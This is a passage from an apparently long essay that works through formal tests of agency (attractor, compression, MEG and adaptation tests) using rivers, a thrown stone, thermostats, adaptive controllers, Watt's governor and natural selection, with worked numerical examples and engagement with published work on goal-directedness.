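A river passes the attractor test by the same reasoning. Take the system to be a landscape and the water on it, with rain as an outside supply. Rain can land anywhere in the area that the river drains, and whatever doesn't evaporate or soak away ends up at the river's mouth. The starting region ends at the ridge line, because rain that lands a metre beyond it flows into another river. (The target has to be the mouth rather than the sea. The sea covers most of the planet, so "somewhere in the sea" is hardly a small target.)

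The river is also more robust than the ball. A barrier that would stop the ball permanently only delays the water, which backs up behind a fallen tree or a landslide until it reaches the lowest point along the top, then spills over and flows on. This robustness is considerable, but it too has limits. In a dry climate, the new lake may evaporate as fast as it fills and never overflow.

Retargetability separates rivers from agents more clearly. Flipping one sign in the code of Flint's ball-moving robot could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest. Even a thermostat can be given a new target by turning its dial. No similarly small change will send a river to a hilltop. Someone with a spade might breach the bank of a flooding river and send the water to a different mouth, but only at the few places where the river was already about to leave its course,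 and only towards lower ground.

The attractor test is too lax to be a test of agency, and Flint didn't offer it as one. The essay describes optimizing systems as a wider class than goal-directed agents. A robot that moves a ball to a chosen place belongs to both classes, while a tree is only an optimizing system. A river belongs with the tree because neither has a separate part that does the optimizing. In a river, the water cuts the bed and the bed steers the water.

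### The path of a falling stone

To pass the compression test, a goal has to predict the whole path, not just the endpoint. Orseau and colleagues use this requirement to dismiss the idea that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. Newton's laws predict a thrown stone's parabola directly, whereas a goal of reaching the ground gives no reason to expect a parabola rather than some other curve.

Physics does have a short objective that yields the parabola, however. The principle of least action assigns a number, the action, to every path that a stone could take between two given points in a given time. For a stone of one kilogram, the action is

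S = ∫ (½v² − gh) dt,

where v is the stone's speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The path the stone really takes is the one with the smallest action. Suppose someone throws a stone straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. With g rounded to 10 metres per second squared, four possible paths compare as follows.

| Height over time | Highest point | Action |
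|---|---|---|
| Stays at the height of the hand | 0 m | 0 |
| Rises and falls at one steady speed | 5 m | −25 |
| Parabola | 5 m | −33.3 |
| Parabola, twice as high | 10 m | 0 |

The stone actually follows the third path, and every other path between the same endpoints has a larger action. If the thrower adds steady sideways motion, the stone traces a parabola. We can predict that parabola by assuming the stone's goal is to keep the action small, but not by assuming its goal is to reach the ground.

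A small action is a strange goal, though, because the principle picks out a path only once we specify where and when the path ends. We usually attribute a goal to a system to predict where it will end up, but here we have to know that already. With Newton's rule, we can predict the stone's path from only its present position and velocity. Its upward speed drops by 10 metres per second every second, and its sideways speed stays the same.

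The compression test can measure this difference. Suppose the stone could land on any centimetre of a 100-metre stretch of ground. Specifying one of these 10,000 places takes about 13 bits. If the two descriptions are otherwise equally long, the test favours the device by about 10,000 to 1, and specifying the landing time increases those odds further. A defender of the agent view could avoid those bits by calculating the landing point from the launch velocity, but the formula for doing so is Newton's rule again.

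The action isn't always the least possible, either. It is for a thrown stone, but not for a weight bobbing on a spring over any stretch longer than half a cycle, where some slightly different paths have a smaller action than the real one. The real path is only stationary, which means the action barely changes when the path changes by a tiny amount. A system trying to keep its action small would have no reason to follow a path that is only stationary. The principle is better understood as a compact way of writing the laws of motion, and the stone still counts as a device.

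### Do river networks save energy?

Rivers are a harder case than stones because hydrologists have found an objective that predicts the branching pattern of a whole river network, which would otherwise take a long description. Rodríguez-Iturbe, Rinaldo and colleagues (1992), in *Energy Dissipation, Runoff Production, and the Three-Dimensional Structure of River Basins*, derived the main features of these networks from three principles. Each link dissipates as little energy as possible, so does the network as a whole, and every unit of channel area dissipates the same amount.

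These principles led to a model called the optimal channel network, which Colaiori, Flammini and colleagues, in *An Analytical and Numerical Study of Optimal Channel Networks*, describe step by step. They divide a landscape into square cells. Each cell receives one unit of rain and passes all its water to a single neighbour, the one that gives the largest drop. The flow through a cell is therefore proportional to A, the number of cells that drain through it, including itself. The energy that the water loses there is the flow times the drop in height. In real rivers the drop is smaller where the flow is larger, roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √A, so the energy lost in a cell is proportional to A × 1 ÷ √A = √A. The total for the network is

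E = sum over all cells of A^γ, with γ about 0.5.

This formula gives a lower total per cell of distance when streams merge. Two streams that run side by side, each draining 8 cells, add 2 × √8 ≈ 5.7 for every cell of distance they cover, while a single stream that drains all 16 adds √16 = 4. But water from distant cells has to take a detour to reach a shared channel, and the balance between these two effects produces a branching tree.

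A standard way to compare the trees with real river networks is Hack's law, in which the length of a river's longest stream is proportional to area^h, where area is the area the river drains. Colaiori and colleagues give the accepted value for real rivers as h = 0.57 ± 0.06. The network with the lowest energy, the global minimum, has h = 0.5, which is just outside that range. If a basin's area is 100 times larger, its main stream is 10 times as long with an exponent of 0.5 and nearly 14 times as long with an exponent of 0.57.

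In a network at a local minimum, no small rerouting of the water would save energy, although a complete redesign might. Colaiori and colleagues found that the statistics of such networks resemble data from real rivers more closely than those of the global minimum do. *Local minimal energy landscapes in river networks* suggests that this is because only exceptional events can change a river's course radically, so a network that has reached a local minimum will probably stay there.

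Later work on the same idea also found a good but incomplete fit. *Critical Nodes in River Networks* generated networks by local minimization on a 50-by-50 grid, a method that recreates several properties of natural networks. Strong and Mudd (2022), in *Explaining the climate sensitivity of junction geometry in global river networks*, tested an energy-minimizing theory on a worldwide dataset of places where two channels join. The theory explained much of the variation in junction shape, including the effect of climate, but not why minor tributaries tend to join large rivers on the outside of big bends.

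Here an objective does compress the description of a river's shape. Listing the drainage directions on a 50 by 50 grid takes 7,500 bits if each of the 2,500 cells can drain to any of eight neighbours, while the formula for E fits on one line. Some of this success comes from taking the value of γ from measurements of real rivers, but a single number can't account for the shape of a whole network.

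Whether the landscape counts as an agent under the compression test therefore depends on the competing device. A list of 7,500 bits is easy to beat. A short rule for erosion is harder to beat, such as one under which water runs down the steepest slope and carries away more soil where more water flows. *Cellular Models for River Networks* describes a simulated landscape that evolves by local rules, with no assumption about energy. In one sample, E still fell almost without interruption from 7,600 to a plateau between 6,700 and 6,800, then dropped by only about 1 percent in 50,000 steps. Low energy can thus be a by-product of rules that don't include it. There is also a mathematical reason to expect a link between erosion and low energy. *Trees, networks, and hydrology* (Rinaldo, Banavar and Maritan, 2006) starts from the exact result that networks with minimal energy loss are stationary solutions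 of the general equation for how landscapes evolve, which means that erosion no longer changes the pattern once a landscape has such a network.

The erosion rule has two advantages over the goal. Given the starting terrain, it predicts which network will form, whereas the goal is compatible with a great many local minima. It also explains why the landscape gets stuck in one. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' test choose what is best in the long run, apart from random mistakes. A landscape stuck in a local minimum consistently fails to go through a small rise in energy now to reach a large saving later, as we should expect of a device that responds only to the slope beneath it. The river therefore looks more like a device than an agent, though this isn't certain, since nobody has written out both descriptions and counted the bits.

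A river is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' internal-search criterion, although the program that Colaiori and colleagues used to imitate one is. The program looks for the global minimum of E by simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes to a network and keeps or rejects each one according to its effect on E.

### A perfect score for running downhill

MEG gives the river the highest score possible. MacDermott and colleagues did not work through this case, and the calculation here is an original application of their formula. Divide a map into square cells, and treat each cell as a separate decision about which of its eight neighbours the water will flow to. Let the utility function be "the lower the next cell, the better". If the water always flows to the lowest neighbour and no two neighbours tie for lowest, the best predictor gives the right direction a probability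 of 1, and the score for each cell is

ln 1 − ln (1 ÷ 8) = ln 8 = 2.08 nats.

Where two neighbours tie, the predictor must divide its probability equally between them, so the score is ln 8 − ln 2 = 1.39. A patch of hillside with 20 cells and no ties scores 41.6, the highest possible score for any system with the same choices.

This happens because MEG compares a goal's predictions only with a uniform guess. Running water is highly predictable, so a goal that fits it does far better than guessing. The rule "water flows to the lowest neighbouring cell" predicts just as well without mentioning a goal, but MEG's formula doesn't compare the goal with this rule. The compression test does, so it handles the river better.

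The choice of target also makes a top score easy to get. The height of the next cell is almost the same as the direction of flow, so the water is nearly being scored on its own actions. A more distant target gives a lower score. Suppose the utility function rewards only reaching the sea, and that three of the eight neighbours of each cell lead there while the other five lead to dead ends. The three are equally good, so the best predictor gives each a probability of 1/3, and the score falls to ln 8 − ln 3 = 0.98 nats per cell. That is still well above zero, so a modeller who knew nothing about gravity would have to conclude that there was substantial evidence of a goal.

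The calculation also assumes that water follows the steepest descent. *Alluvial connectivity in multi‐channel networks in rivers and estuaries* notes that this is reasonable on steep terrain, but that the channels of estuaries and braided rivers (which split and rejoin around bars of sediment) need not follow it. A path along these channels may climb in places, and in an estuary the tide reverses the flow. MEG would be lower there, but this would not indicate a weaker goal of reaching the sea.

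### When sea level falls

The adaptation test checks whether a system changes its policy when its actions have different effects, and at first sight a river does this. If sea level falls and exposes ground steeper than the old riverbed, the water speeds up over the new slope and cuts into it. The fast water wears back the upper edge of the steep stretch, so the stretch moves upstream. After thousands of years, the change at the river's mouth may have deepened its channel far inland.

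To apply Kenton and colleagues' procedure, we need two variables and their mechanisms. Let V be the water's course through the last kilometre of the river. Its mechanism is the shape of the channel, which determines where the water runs and how fast. Let W be the drop at the river's mouth. Its mechanism is sea level.

The experimenter lowers the sea, holds everything else fixed by lining the rest of the riverbed with concrete, and waits. The result depends heavily on the length of the wait, since after ten years there might be nothing to see. It also depends on V being the last kilometre, because erosion can't work its way upstream through concrete and a stretch far inland would show no response. The last kilometre does respond, so the experimenter draws an arrow from sea level to the shape of the channel.

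The channel's course counts as a decision only if this arrow is a terminal edge. This requires, among other things, that the channel still respond to the drop at the mouth when the drop no longer affects anything further along. The river meets this condition, because its bed cuts down just the same whether the falling water stirs up a harbour or vanishes into a pipe.

The other condition is that the response must disappear when the water's course no longer affects anything further along. Suppose engineers build a shaft at the end of the last kilometre, pump away all the water that arrives, and keep the drop into the shaft at whatever height they choose, regardless of how the water has flowed or how deep the bed has become. The water's course through that kilometre then affects nothing beyond it. A mouse in this position would stop adapting, but the river will still start to cut into its bed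 faster if the engineers increase the drop from 5 metres to 50. The arrow is therefore not a terminal edge, and the procedure does not label the water's course a decision.

Normally, as a river cuts down its bed, the drop at its mouth shrinks and the cutting slows. If engineers removed this feedback by keeping the drop constant, the river would respond more strongly than before, and its bed would go on deepening. The force of the water shapes the channel, and a large drop increases that force whether or not the erosion achieves anything.

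The shaft experiment directly rules out the river as an agent, without relying on the disputed assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. This conclusion is also useful to an engineer planning a dam or a harbour, who should expect a river to respond to the slopes and flows that reach it, but not to look for another way to the sea.

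## Is a thermostat an agent?

Unlike a river, a thermostat has a target temperature that anyone can read off its dial and change, and someone designed it for a purpose. Yet the simplest kind is little more than a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit, so philosophers and AI researchers have long used thermostats to argue about how little a thing needs in order to have a goal.

### Three beliefs and a goal

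In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, considered a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above its setting and on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

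McCarthy admitted that we don't need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he thought the description was legitimate, and that such a simple case made it clearer what ascribing beliefs involves. He also had practical reasons for describing more complicated machines this way. We often can't observe a program's current state, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow, but we may still be able to trace a fault to something the program falsely believes.

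He took an example from his own heating system. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether one thermostat wrongly "believed" that the rooms were cold or another wrongly "believed" that the water was cold. Neither did. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

The philosopher John Searle objected that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He argued that a theory that denies this is false and gives us no way to tell minds from livers. McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery, only to systems where doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about them. For example, we can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room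 is too hot. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which a number system should include even though nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set of one thing.

McCarthy's answer depends on who is describing the thermostat, since a heating engineer gains nothing from talk of fooling it. Searle's objection is about beliefs of the kind people have, but a system might pursue a goal without any. Orseau and colleagues cite Dennett, who takes a position between the two and describes the thermostat as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance.

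### A room on a cold day

An invented example lets us run the formal tests on a thermostat. It is 5°C outside and the dial is at 20. In each step of a quarter of an hour, the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature T and the temperature outside, and the heater adds 2.5 degrees if it is on:

next T = T − 0.1 × (T − 5) + 2.5 × (1 if on, 0 if off).

The room would settle at 30 degrees if the heater were always on and at 5 if it were always off. The thermostat reads the temperature to the nearest degree and turns the heater on at 20 or below and off at 21 or above. A room that starts at 5 degrees passes 20 after nine steps. The heater then settles into a pattern of being on for three steps out of five, and the room stays between about 19 and 21.

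Suppose we describe the thermostat instead as an agent that wants the room to be as close to 20 as possible after the next step. From 20 degrees, heating leads to 21 and not heating leads to 18.5, so the agent should heat. From 21, heating leads to 21.9 and not heating to 19.4, so it should not. The goal therefore predicts the same behaviour as the rule at every reading. (With a finer sensor the two would come apart slightly, because an agent with this goal would keep heating up to 20.28 degrees.)

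In the compression test, a rule and a goal that both predict every action perfectly can differ only in length. If the two descriptions are equally long, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 1/2, and it stays there however long we watch. If the goal takes one more bit to write down, it gets half the weight, and the probability falls to

0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 1/3.

With ten extra bits it is about 1 in 1,000. A choice of programming language could easily make a difference of ten bits.

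Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on goals when devices are penalized for computing time. That would classify the thermostat as a device, but for reasons that have little to do with thermostats. If the rule and the goal take 20 bits each, the goal now counts as if it took 40, which makes the device about a million times as probable as the agent. The rule is penalized for its computing time, but over a hundred steps, one comparison per step adds far too small a penalty to cancel that difference.

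We can also try the habit-learning version that Orseau and colleagues ran in their gridworld. With two possible actions, the first action in a new situation has a probability of 1/2, and repetitions of it have probabilities of 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so n identical actions have a joint probability of 1 ÷ (n + 1). If the reading is 20 or below in 60 of 100 steps and 21 or above in the other 40, the record has a probability of 1/61 × 1/41 = 1/2,501 for a device that distinguishes only these two situations.

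If the agent's goal is equally likely to be any whole number of degrees from 5 to 30, the right goal has a weight of 1/26. The observer must also learn how reliably the system pursues that goal, which multiplies the weight by 1/101 and gives 1/2,626. The other goals predict so badly that they add almost nothing. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is 49 percent.

This apparent confirmation of the close call is an accident of the set-up. If we treat readings of 19, 20 and 21 as three separate situations, the device family has more habits to learn, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent rises to 93 percent. If we keep two situations and watch for 1,000 steps, it rises to 90 percent, because the device family allows for a thermostat that is less reliable when cold than when warm, and that flexibility lowers the family's probability.

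Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, offers a way to choose between the mechanical and goal-based descriptions of a thermostat. One physical generalization covers everything a thermostat does to keep a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit: its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. Bennett holds that where a single mechanism matches a single goal, the mechanical description should prevail and the goal-based one is false. He compares the thermostat to a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue. If we found that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, most of us would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" On his view, the existence of such a mechanism makes the goal-based description false even if we have not discovered the mechanism.

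Bennett's tie-breaker seems right for the thermostat. A possible answer to it comes from McCarthy, who wrote before Bennett's paper. Thermostats measure and represent temperature in many different ways, but they all have the same three beliefs, so a goal unifies things that have no mechanism in common. However, the rule "heat when the reading is 20 or below" also covers all those thermostats, and it refers to neither a mechanism nor a goal.

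### What a jammed switch has in common with a thermostat

The thermostat gets a perfect MEG score if each step counts as a separate decision and utility is closeness to 20 degrees after the next step. The best predictor is then right every time, so each choice between on and off adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the score, for a total of about 69 nats over 100 steps.

The total keeps growing for as long as the thermostat runs. A go player who chooses among 250 moves 150 times can't score more than 150 × ln 250 = 828 nats. The thermostat passes that limit after 1,195 steps, which take less than two weeks. Dividing each total by the number of decisions would give the go player a much higher score, but largely because go offers more options at each turn.

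A heater whose switch has jammed on scores just as well. If the modeller still counts "on" and "off" as its options, the utility function "the warmer the better" predicts its behaviour perfectly, and it scores 0.69 nats per step. The thermostat therefore scores no higher for responding to the room, which is the one thing it does that the jammed switch doesn't.

The attractor test comes closer to detecting this. The room reaches the target band from any starting temperature, and if an open window cools it to 10 degrees, it is back at 20 seven steps after the window is closed. The dial also makes the system highly retargetable. Turning it to 23 gives the room a new target, and the heater runs 72 percent of the time instead of 60. But the heater can only keep the room 25 degrees warmer than the outside, so the room no longer reaches 20 if the outside temperature falls below −5, and a dial setting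 of 35 just leaves the heater on.

Returning to a target isn't enough, though. A heater with no sensor that adds exactly 1.5 degrees at every step is something like the broken thermostat of Abel and colleagues. At 20 degrees the room loses exactly 1.5 degrees per step, so it settles there from any starting point and after any temporary disturbance. We can tell this heater from a working thermostat only by two further experiments. The first is to lower the temperature outside to 0 and keep it there. The room with the constant heater then settles at 15 degrees, while the thermostat runs its heater more and keeps the room near 20. The second is to change the target with the dial, which the constant heater doesn't have.

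The difference between a thermostat and a constant heater matters on views that locate agency in how a system is organized. Abel and colleagues quote the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who calls agency "the organizational framework within which both behavioral and mental processes operate". A thermostat has a rudimentary form of this organization. It senses the room's temperature, compares the reading with a reference value, acts, and senses the result. The constant heater has no such loop, even on a day when it keeps its room equally warm. On these views, the thermostat therefore resembles an agent in its organization and not only in how we describe it, although its loop contains only one comparison.

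### When the heater cools

Now suppose that a fault makes the heater cool the room by 2.5 degrees per step instead of warming it. At 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the heater on and the room drops to 16. Because 16 is too cold, the heater stays on. The temperature falls toward −20 degrees and is below freezing after seven steps. If the thermostat had left the heater off, the room would have settled at 5 degrees.

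The thermostat follows the same rule as before, so an experimenter who applies the adaptation test will draw no arrow from the heater's effect to the thermostat's policy and will find no agent. The test requires a change in the rule, not just in behaviour. When the weather turns colder, the heater runs for longer only because the thermostat is applying the same rule to different readings.

Kenton and colleagues use the reversed heater to argue that whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what the modeller includes in the system. The finished thermostat can't respond to the change. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. A system that includes both the thermostat and the process that created it does adapt, so it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

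Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A training algorithm adjusts an AI system's policy so that it earns more reward. Most systems trained like this would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them in a changed environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent, while the learned policy generally isn't, because it is frozen once training ends. They regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They think anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour will often need to consider that process too, though they concede that this may seem inconvenient.

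### Does the agency belong to the designer?

One objection is that an object can pass the test solely because of how it was made or chosen. Kenton and colleagues give a rock that happens to fit a pipe as an example of a non-agent. But if a plumber chose the rock to block the pipe, the plumber would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock together with its selection process adapts. A radiator with no controls adapts in the same way, because the installer would have fitted a bigger one in a colder house. Once we include the people who chose or made it, nearly any useful object passes, with or without a feedback loop like the thermostat's.

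The procedure for finding utilities also suggests that the goal of "thermostat plus designer" is the designer's. It counts the room's temperature as something the combined system values for its own sake only if temperature still influences the design when it has no further effects. Suppose a manufacturer's designer cares about sales, and buyers would pay the same for a thermostat whatever it did to their rooms. The designer would then have no reason to reverse the wiring for a heater that cooled the room. The arrow from temperature to design would disappear, and the procedure would label revenue as the utility. For someone who builds a thermostat for their own home, the utility would be comfort. In both cases, keeping the room at 20 degrees is a means to the designer's goal.

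The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* takes a similar view. It describes a thermostat as having preferences embedded in it, such as keeping people comfortable, which the thermostat arguably doesn't know it has, and adds that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. (The textbook does call the thermostat an agent, but it uses the word for anything that acts in an environment, including the wind.)

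The comparison with reinforcement learning is therefore loose. A designer who cares about sales values room temperature only for its effect on them, whereas a training algorithm adjusts the policy according to the reward alone. It would adjust the policy in the same way even if we cut every further effect of the reward. Reward is thus a utility of the training process in its own right. The engineers who chose the reward are a further creation process behind the training, and the modeller has to decide whether to include them.

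Which system to test depends on what we want to predict. A manufacturer that wants to know how next year's thermostats will work with a new kind of heater should consider the thermostat and the design team together. Someone going away for a week in January should consider the thermostat alone, because if the heater is reversed, the pipes will freeze long before any designer learns of the problem.

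### A thermostat that checks its own heater

A thermostat can deal with a reversed heater by itself if it has a small addition that swaps its rule whenever the room gets colder while the heater is on. When the room drops from 20 to 16, the thermostat switches to the opposite rule, "on at 21 or above, off at 20 or below". The heater then stays off, and the room drifts to 5 degrees instead of −20. On a 30-degree summer day, the same thermostat would use the faulty heater as an air conditioner, keeping the room near 20 by running it 40 percent of the time.

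However, this thermostat makes a bad mistake on a very cold night. If it is −10 degrees outside, a room at 20 degrees loses 3 degrees per step, and a working heater adds only 2.5. The room cools to 19.5 with the heater on, so the thermostat swaps its rule and turns off a heater that could have kept the room at 15.

The thermostat fails the adaptation test for the same reason. The arrow from the heater's effect to the thermostat's rule should disappear when the switch no longer affects anything. But if the experimenter disconnects the switch and warms or cools the room directly, the thermostat still keeps its rule when the room gets warmer and swaps it when the room gets colder. The arrow remains, so the thermostat fails in the same way the river did.

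A better thermostat compares how the temperature changes from the same starting point with the heater on and with it off. To do this, it occasionally does the opposite of what its rule specifies and records the result. At 20 degrees, it would record the following:

| Situation | Change with heater on | Change with heater off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working heater, 5°C outside | +1.0 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
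| Reversed heater, 5°C outside | −4.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Working heater, −10°C outside | −0.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 |

The thermostat swaps its rule only when the difference is clearly negative, so the cold night no longer misleads it. If the experimenter disconnects the switch, the difference is zero whatever happens to the room, and the thermostat keeps its original rule. The arrow from the heater's effect to the rule vanishes, as it should. It remains when the temperature has no further effects, since the thermostat works the same way in an empty house. This thermostat therefore passes the adaptation test with no designer included. (Its occasional experiments cost a little comfort, so it isn't the perfect chooser that Kenton and colleagues' theorem assumes.)

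### When a controller doesn't know which way to push

Control engineers have solved a harder version of the problem. Let y be the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, and let u be the controller's output, which can be of any size and either sign. The gap changes at the rate

dy/dt = a × y + b × u,

where the controller knows neither a nor b, not even whether b is positive or negative. (A real room also needs an extra term for the steady pull of the weather.) In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved a conjecture that a controller has to know the sign of b. A standard version of his idea is

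u = k² × cos(k) × y, with dk/dt = y².

The number k grows as long as there is a gap. As k grows, cos(k) keeps changing sign, so the controller pushes one way, then the other, harder each time. Eventually it pushes hard enough in the right direction to close the gap, and k stops growing.

To see why this has to work, multiply the first equation by y and replace y² with dk/dt. Adding up the result over time gives

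½y² = constant + a × k + b × (k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k).

If k grew forever, the k² sin k term would swing between ever larger positive and negative values, eventually making the right-hand side negative. The left-hand side can't be negative, so k must stop growing, which is possible only if the gap shrinks to zero. Before then, the controller may push hard in the wrong direction for a while.

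Control engineers would call this controller adaptive, and it is an agent under the one-line version of Kenton and colleagues' definition because it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. However, it isn't an agent under their full procedure. Any lasting gap makes k grow, whatever caused the gap, so the controller keeps changing its policy even when its output is disconnected.

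Extremum seeking, another standard technique, passes both tests. It suits cases where the best setting is unknown in advance or drifts. The controller tries settings slightly above and below the current one and moves towards whichever gives the better result. Suppose a fan at setting u produces a benefit of 10 − (u − 6)², and the controller starts at 4. Setting 5 gives 9 and setting 3 gives 1, so the controller moves up. If the best setting shifts from 6 to 2, the two results swap and it moves down. If someone disconnects the fan, both trials give the same result and the controller stays where it is.

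### Adaptation without planning

The adaptation test counts the thermostat that compares the effects of on and off as an agent, but not the ordinary one. The new thermostat still works if someone wires the heater or fan in reverse, but it can't predict anything. It detects a faulty heater only by letting the room get colder, and it would do nothing in advance about a fault that was certain to occur tomorrow.

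Planning, in the sense of predicting consequences before acting, can exist without this kind of adaptation. A thermostat could have a formula for the room's temperature built in. At 20 degrees it would calculate that heating leads to 21 and not heating to 18.5, score both results by their distance from 20, and pick the better one. It would be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' internal-search criterion, because it searches through options using an explicit objective and the criterion sets no minimum on the number of options. An ordinary thermostat has the same effect on the room but is not an optimizer. If the heater started cooling the room instead of warming it, the thermostat with the formula would still predict that heating adds 2.5 degrees, so it would keep the heater on and drive the room towards −20.

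| Controller | Passes the adaptation test | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | no | no |
| Thermostat with a fixed formula for the room | no | yes |
| Thermostat that compares on and off | yes | no |
| Extremum seeking | yes | no |

A fifth controller could do both by using its comparisons to correct the formula, which would take only a few more lines of code. Neither property requires anything we would normally call intelligence, and a test for one gives no information about the other.

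### The model in Watt's governor

The centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to control steam engines, is an older device similar to the thermostat. Two heavy balls spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down again.

One can describe this device in the language of active inference, a theory mostly applied to brains, according to which an organism acts to make what it senses match what it predicts. Let s be the engine's speed, s* the speed that the governor "expects", and v the opening of the valve. The prediction error is ½(s − s*)², and a governor that moves the valve in the direction that reduces this error will follow, in simplified form,

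dv/dt = −c × (s − s*) × (change in s per unit of v),

where c is a positive constant. The last factor is a tiny model of the engine, which amounts to "more steam, more speed". In 2020 Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg worked out a fuller description of this kind, with a model of the steam engine for the governor. They suggested that the model exists only in an observer's description of the governor. Since almost any system can be described as reducing prediction errors, they also doubted that such a description explains much about minds.

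Suppose someone fits the governor's valve backwards, as with the reversed heater, so that the outward swing of the balls opens it. The engine then speeds up when it is already too fast. For the governor to recover, the last factor in the equation would have to change sign, but the linkage fixes that sign. The comparing thermostat stores the corresponding number and can revise it. An observer could describe either machine as having a model of the world, but only the thermostat's model can change with experience.

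### Where does the rule end and the memory begin?

This contrast depends on treating the stored number as part of the thermostat's rule, but one could equally call it an input. The comparing thermostat runs a single, unchanging program that takes the whole history of readings and gives an action. Described this way, it has one fixed policy and doesn't adapt.

Abel and colleagues make this argument in general. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. The answer depends on the choice of frame. If any change in output counts as adaptation, even the ordinary thermostat adapts whenever the weather changes, but if only a change in the complete program counts, hardly anything adapts. The boundary of the system is also a choice. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a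 person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of the system. That doesn't follow. A train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the carriage or the track, but once we have chosen, anyone who measures it will get the same answer. Abel and colleagues are right that somebody has to choose, but they go too far in calling the choice arbitrary. A homeowner who worries about a reversed heater has a good reason to count the stored number as part of the rule, because that number determines whether the pipes will freeze.

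Kagan and colleagues look for an objective feature in how a system processes information, and they distinguish three classes:

- In class I, the output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise. The factor may vary over time but can't depend on the input, so someone who knows how the system works can recover the input from the output.
- In class II, a fixed operation changes the input in a way that can't be undone, and the system may have a memory.
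- In class III, the operation itself changes in response to what the system has done before.

They argue that only a system in class III can have agency, although not every system in class III does.

Thermostats are hard to place in this scheme. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in class II, but "bang-bang" is an engineer's name for on/off control. They may have meant to distinguish a thermostat with a single switching point from one like McCarthy's, which leaves the heater as it is within a two-degree band and so needs a memory of whether the heater is on. But even a thermostat with a single switching point doesn't fit their definition of class I, because it turns the heater on at both 12 and 19 degrees, so nobody could work out the temperature from the position of the switch.

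Their simulation doesn't settle the matter, because the simulated device works like a heater on a timer, not a thermostat in the usual sense. A regular signal turns it on for half of each cycle and off for the other half, regardless of the input. Its lack of memory and adaptation is therefore no evidence about a device that responds to room temperature.

None of this affects their main conclusion about the ordinary thermostat, which is outside class III wherever one draws the line between the other two classes. But class III also contains many things that aren't agents. Their own example is an electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity to keep its internal activity near a set level, and they say it doesn't learn. The thermostat that swaps its rule whenever the room cools with the heater on is also in class III, and it would turn off a working heater on a −10 degree night.

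## Is natural selection an agent?

Natural selection takes place wherever individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring resemble their parents. Nobody designed the process, and it has no sensor or dial. Yet it has produced eyes and wings, and biologists explain such traits by what they are for, just as we normally explain an agent's work.

### A moth, a lineage or a population

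We have to choose a system before we can test it, and there are three candidates. The first is the organism, such as a moth that rests by day and looks for a mate at night. The second is the lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants, which can change over generations in ways that no single moth can. The third is the process of selection itself, which changes how common each kind of moth is in a population.

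Samir Okasha (2018), in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, distinguishes two habits of thought that are easy to mix up. The first treats an evolved organism as an agent, as when people say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it. The second treats natural selection as the agent, as when people say that Mother Nature picks the best traits and throws away the rest. Okasha thinks the first habit is often justified and the second tends to cause confusion. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees and adds that Darwin felt uneasy about describing nature as something like an agent, though the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice.

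On Okasha's account, an organism can be treated as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Some flowering plants don't meet this condition. Their mitochondria, small structures inside cells, are inherited mostly through seeds rather than pollen. Genes in the mitochondria stop the plant from making pollen, which helps those genes spread but is hardly a goal of the plant. Wilson (2019), in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that unity comes in degrees. People also have conflicting aims and we still count them as agents, so we could equally describe the plant as tolerating its mitochondria.

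Even so, many organisms are fairly easy cases. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) describes dropping a cannonball and a pigeon from a tower. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's whole path, but to predict even roughly what the pigeon will do, we have to assume that it doesn't want to hit the ground. Natural selection, which produced the pigeon, is harder to classify. How we classify it also matters for the argument that simple agents get their goal-directedness from whatever created them, since selection created every organism.

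### The same formula as Bayes' rule

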